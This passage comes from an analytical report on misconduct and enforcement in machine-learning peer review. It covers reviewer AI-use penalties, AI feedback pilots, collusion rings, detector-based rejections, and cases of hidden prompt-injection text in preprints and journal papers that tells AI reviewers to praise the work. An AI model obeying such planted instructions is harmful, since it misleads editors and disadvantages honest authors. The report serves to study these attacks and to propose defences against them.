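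The audit deters reviewers only if the expected penalty exceeds their gain from using a model. The 398 reviewers lost an average of 1.25 papers each. If each paper had a 26.6% chance of acceptance, that is an expected loss of about 0.33 acceptances. With an 18% chance of being caught, a reviewer would break the rule if the time saved was worth more than about 6% of an acceptance. The expected penalty is close to zero for anyone who knows how to avoid the marks.

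The ban may still have reduced careless use. The same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, nearly twice the share under the ban, although ICML took no action over the reviews flagged under the permissive policy. But most reviewers had some choice of policy, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the reviewers under each one.

### Punishing co-authors

When ICML rejected a paper because of its reciprocal reviewer, it also punished that person's co-authors. ICML had about three distinct authors for every paper, and the average paper listed more than three because many people wrote several. If the 497 papers rejected this way were typical, at least 1,000 of their authorships belonged to people ICML hadn't accused of anything. About 130 of those papers would otherwise have been accepted.

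There is a reasonable case for this penalty. Each paper takes up several reviewers' time, and its authors promise a reviewer in return. If that reviewer breaks the rules, the authors haven't kept their promise. The penalty may also deter people more than a personal one would, because few reviewers want to explain to their colleagues why a year's work was wasted.

But co-authors can do little to prevent the offense. Reviews are confidential, so a co-author who checked a reviewer's work would be breaking another rule. A doctoral student may also have no say in which senior colleague does the reviewing. The penalty is the same whether the reviewer had a model write all of the review or only part of it. Agarwal and colleagues state that they made no judgment about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

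ICML's rules go further for other offenses, such as prompt injection and collusion. Agarwal and colleagues warn that ICML may reject every paper that shares an author with an offending one. This can include all of a group leader's submissions, even if the leader knew nothing about the offense. The threat gives leaders a reason to check their papers, which they can at least read before submission. Rejection is much harder to defend for a student whose only connection to the offense is an unrelated paper with the same group leader.

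Conferences could avoid most of this unfairness by penalizing the person who broke the rule, for instance with a ban on submitting or reviewing for several years. A ban wouldn't punish people who had no part in the offense, though it would matter less to someone about to leave research. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a milder alternative, a 2026 pilot for area chairs who are also authors. They and their co-authors can't see the reviews of their own papers until the area chair has finished all assigned meta-reviews. The delay also affects co-authors who did nothing wrong, but only until the meta-reviews are done. This approach suits lateness better than dishonesty, because an area chair can still finish a late meta-review, but a reviewer can't undo having secretly used a model.

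### AI feedback for reviewers

ICLR 2025 tested an AI system that commented on human reviews instead of judging papers, which gives authors less to manipulate. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system used five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 to draft, combine and check suggestions about vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and reviewers could ignore them.

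Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This slightly overstates the effect by leaving out selected reviews that got no feedback, mostly because they were already good. If none of those reviews were revised, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show what the feedback can achieve rather than its average effect.

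Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer responses. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about three percentage points.

ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as better discussion, not arguing for or against papers. The system didn't see the reviewer's scores, and Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to add new criticisms. An author's wording could still affect its feedback when it told a reviewer that the paper had already answered a question, because a paper might claim to have dealt with an objection that it actually avoided. The system limited this risk by making such comments rarely and only with a direct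 quotation. The reviewer could check the quotation, but it would show only that the author made the claim, not that the claim was true.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers from a live deployment and found both benefits and tensions. They recommend designs that protect reviewers' expertise and responsibility. AI feedback for reviewers has also spread to other venues. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar 2026 pilot in language research and warns that a flagged review may not be at fault.

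### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS is testing more direct assistance in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which method the reviewer used. Reviewers and authors must consent, so the results may not apply to people who distrust AI. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

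The experiment could reveal more than ICML's survey did because NeurIPS records all of reviewers' exchanges with its model, so it won't have to rely on reviewers to admit that they asked for a verdict. Researchers could also use the records to study manipulation, although NeurIPS doesn't list this among its aims. They could repeat a reviewer's questions with a reworded version of the paper and see whether the model's answers became more favorable. This test would use real reviewers' questions instead of prompts that researchers invent.

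NeurIPS has also kept authors from practicing on the model that its reviewers use. Authors can get comments on their drafts from a separate Google tool, which NeurIPS says it won't use anywhere in the review process, including the experiment. This helps, but Li and colleagues found that abstracts reworded to raise one model's scores often raise another's too. An author who practices on the Google tool, or on any public model, may therefore still benefit when a reviewer consults a different one.

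## Reported cases of collusion and tampering

Conferences and publishers have caught some people manipulating peer review and accused others of it. The few public cases show which stages of the review process have failed in practice, though much about these cases remains unproved.

### The ring that Littman described

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring at an AI and machine learning conference, which he didn't name because he thought that would do more harm than good. The members told each other the titles of their papers, although authors were supposed to be anonymous, and hid their conflicts of interest. They bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, and wrote very positive reviews of the ones they were assigned. They occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names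 they had discovered. Some also changed their names in the conference system during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for defending weak papers.

The program chairs discovered the ring and spent "countless hours" analyzing it, but nobody has published the analysis, so readers can't check the chairs' conclusions. Littman had no reason to doubt them. He mentions no sanctions and warns that the colluders may never be held to account without better investigative tools.

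We also don't know how many papers the ring got accepted, or how many of those would have been accepted anyway. The second number would be hard to work out even from complete records, because an honest panel might have accepted some of the ring's papers by luck. Littman cites the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and each rejected almost 60% of what the other accepted.

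The failure began at bidding and assignment. A cap on the probability of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper would have limited what each account could achieve, but the conference would also have needed to verify identities, because each duplicate account has its own chance of being assigned the paper. Boehmer and colleagues proposed their ban on review cycles in response to Littman's article. Neither the cap nor the ban would have stopped the threats, because preventing those requires a conference to hide reviewers' names from each other.

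After the article appeared, many scholars contacted Littman with similar stories, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*. He also said that people had alleged the same kind of corruption in the review of US research grants. These accounts are unverified.

### The investigation of ISCA 2019

Littman wrote his article because a junior researcher in computer architecture may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible collusion ring. An investigation into the field's 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) resulted in published findings.

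The investigation of an accepted ISCA 2019 paper began with anonymous emails about it. *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, from ACM's computer architecture group, SIGARCH, explains that a first committee examined whether the review had followed the conference's guidelines and kept authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. The committee questioned the paper's reviewers, according to SIGARCH's *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*. Questioning reviewers is a weak test if some of them are under suspicion.

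ACM and the engineering society IEEE also received complaints about one researcher's conduct around ISCA 2019 and a 2017 conference. In early 2020, a joint committee began examining the complaints with the help of professional investigators, according to a later notice in Communications of the ACM. That October, ACM's Publications Board unanimously found "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had intentionally breached ISCA's review process. They had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores, according to ACM SIGARCH's *JIC Public Announcement Feb 8 2021* (2021).

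ACM's Council also took action against the researcher for repeatedly violating the society's code of ethics, on the recommendation of its ethics committee. ACM SIGARCH complained that ACM had no guidelines on whether such penalties extended beyond publishing, for example to organizing workshops or giving invited talks.

The board's finding about names and scores proves a leak, but not a trade of favorable reviews. A leak still helps a collusion ring, because members learn which reviewers to pressure and can check whether a partner kept a promise.

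In this case, confidentiality failed during review. No assignment rule would have prevented that, because a properly assigned reviewer can still pass on what she sees. The remedy is to limit what people can see. ACM SIGARCH and IEEE TCCA's *Best Practices for Conference Reviewing* (2021) recommends disabling bulk downloads of papers not assigned to the reviewer and warning reviewers that violations can lead to bans. A conference could also record who opens which reviews, to give investigators a short list of suspects after a leak.

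### Hidden instructions in preprints

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints by authors from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favorably. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers, all on the same preprint server. Searches of four other servers found none.

Seven of the 18 papers contained exactly the same text, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied the instructions from each other. This is probably right, but Lin's method exaggerates the pattern because a search for known phrases would miss instructions with original wording.

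Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would make the model do something conspicuous that doesn't benefit the author, whereas all of these instructions asked for praise.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* also rejects the defense. ICML banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models to produce reviews, but the document compares the authors to someone who offers a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. ICML found a "handful" of cases among its accepted papers that year. It didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. It contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board.

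*AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that several authors withdrew papers, some apologized, and several institutions opened investigations. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted that guidelines in South Korea banned hidden prompts by September 2026.

### The Taylor & Francis retraction

Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025. In October 2026, Taylor & Francis published a paper containing such an instruction in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing, pointed out the instruction on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation. On November 19 it confirmed that it had retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

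The five authors worked at Northeast Forestry University in China. Neither the lead author nor the university answered Jones's questions for *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (2026). But Taylor & Francis said the authors had confirmed adding the instruction to a revised manuscript, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read papers, authors who game the system and publishers who leave steps such as copyediting to machines.

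Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, which the research sleuth Nick Brown found by searching for such text out of curiosity. A preprint had a hidden instruction inside one of its figures, but the version a journal later published did not.

None of these reports identifies a review that a hidden instruction changed, or even shows that a reviewer gave one of the papers to a model. If the authors in the Taylor & Francis case added the instruction only when they revised the paper, it can't have affected the first round of reviews.

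Such instructions can work under test conditions. Tomorrow's Publisher cites an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* with simulated medical reviews, in which hidden instructions raised the scores given by three AI systems. In some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all, and giving the models stricter instructions didn't reliably prevent this. But in Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The effect on a real paper therefore depends on what the reviewer asks the AI, which outsiders rarely know.

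In all of these cases, the weak point was manuscript intake, where nobody noticed that the file contained text a reader couldn't see. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software recognizes in an image of the page. A person can then look at any mismatch. The Taylor & Francis case suggests that journals should repeat this check for every revision, since checking only the first submission would have missed the instruction.

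But screening for hidden instructions can implicate the wrong person. Like ICML, NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, to catch those who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the AI researcher Sara Atito noticed the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and then in the organizers' copy of her own paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the papers. Investigators should therefore examine the file the author uploaded, not the copy reviewers received.

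### The NeurIPS position papers

Enforcement can also harm people who followed the rules. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copyediting or similar minor changes. The track's chairs enforced this with Pangram, the AI-text detector that also appeared in the ICML trial (NeurIPS, 2026).

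Pangram splits a paper into passages and flags those it considers AI-generated. With its usual passages of about 250 to 350 words, it flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 969 submissions. The chairs worried that a little AI text could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, which reduced that share to 2.2%. They then acted on 301 papers:

| Outcome | Passages flagged | Further grounds | Papers |
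|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without appeal | 80% or more | Several solo-authored submissions, or an author with another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected without appeal | 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The chairs had some good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human writing. They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none had half or more of its passages flagged. This result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.9%. If 700 of the submitters had obeyed the policy, at most about 13 would have been wrongly flagged at that rate. Fewer than one would have been at the rate of under 0.1% that the chairs quote from audits of Pangram. Most of the 301 papers therefore probably contained a lot of AI-written text.

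However, papers from 2022 can't show how Pangram treats authors who used AI in ways the policy allowed. The chairs tested this on only ten passages for each kind of use. Pangram flagged none of the passages from permitted uses, but zero out of ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. A paper is rejected only if most of its passages are flagged, so scattered errors wouldn't get it rejected. But if Pangram misclassifies translated text as AI-written, it could wrongly flag every passage of a paper that an author wrote in Chinese and had a model translate. The chairs classed translation as borderline permissible.

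A dispute began after an author complained on Reddit about a rejection. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes arguments over circular reasoning, false positives and the fairness of relying on a closed-source detector. The charge of circularity has some merit because, although the chairs had independent evidence about Pangram's accuracy on other texts, they listed no grounds beyond its score for 77 of the 178 papers rejected without appeal.

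The rules for the 79 papers could also compound a mistake. An author whose paper scored 85% could normally appeal, but not if a co-author had another paper rejected. If Pangram had misjudged that other paper, its error also removed the chance to appeal this one.

For the 123 papers in the last group, authors had to show, normally through a version history, that they had developed the substance before using AI and checked the text afterwards. The policy they had agreed to didn't tell them to keep drafts, so an honest author who had overwritten old files might have had little to show. The chairs required this proof from authors because they thought it wrong for the community to bear the burden of making finer distinctions. They also acknowledged that responsible heavy users of AI are "often indistinguishable" from people who broke the policy.

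The failure, if there was one, was in how submissions were screened before review. The obvious safeguard is to treat a detector's score as a reason to ask questions and let everyone answer before a final rejection. Even at half an hour each, reading evidence from the other 178 papers would have taken about 90 hours. When ICML rejected 497 papers over reviewers' use of AI, Agarwal and colleagues instead relied on randomly chosen phrases, so the risk of accusing an innocent reviewer was tiny and could be calculated.

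### Why the cases can't be counted

We can't estimate how common manipulation is from these cases, because we don't know what share of it is discovered. Lin found 18 preprints with hidden instructions and calls that number a lower bound. If one in ten authors who used hidden instructions left them in a public version, there were about 180 such papers, but if one in a thousand did, there were about 18,000.

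The people who get caught are also unusually careless. An author can hide an instruction in the version of a paper submitted to a conference, where files are private, and delete the instruction before posting the paper online. A collusion ring whose members bid modestly and write plausible reviews leaves much less evidence than one that sends threatening emails. The methods in the known cases may therefore not be typical, and a safeguard that would have caught these people may not catch others.

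Official complaints are also a poor measure of how common collusion is. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims of misconduct for the 2025 fiscal year, of which 14 concerned peer review. The number is small for such a large publisher, but a victim of collusion usually sees only what looks like an ordinary rejection. The public posts in which reviewers look for bidding partners don't show whether any deals followed.

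Conferences could estimate much better how common hidden text is by checking every file at submission and publishing the number of cases, including those among rejected papers. Collusion is harder to count because honest experts can leave the same records as colluders.
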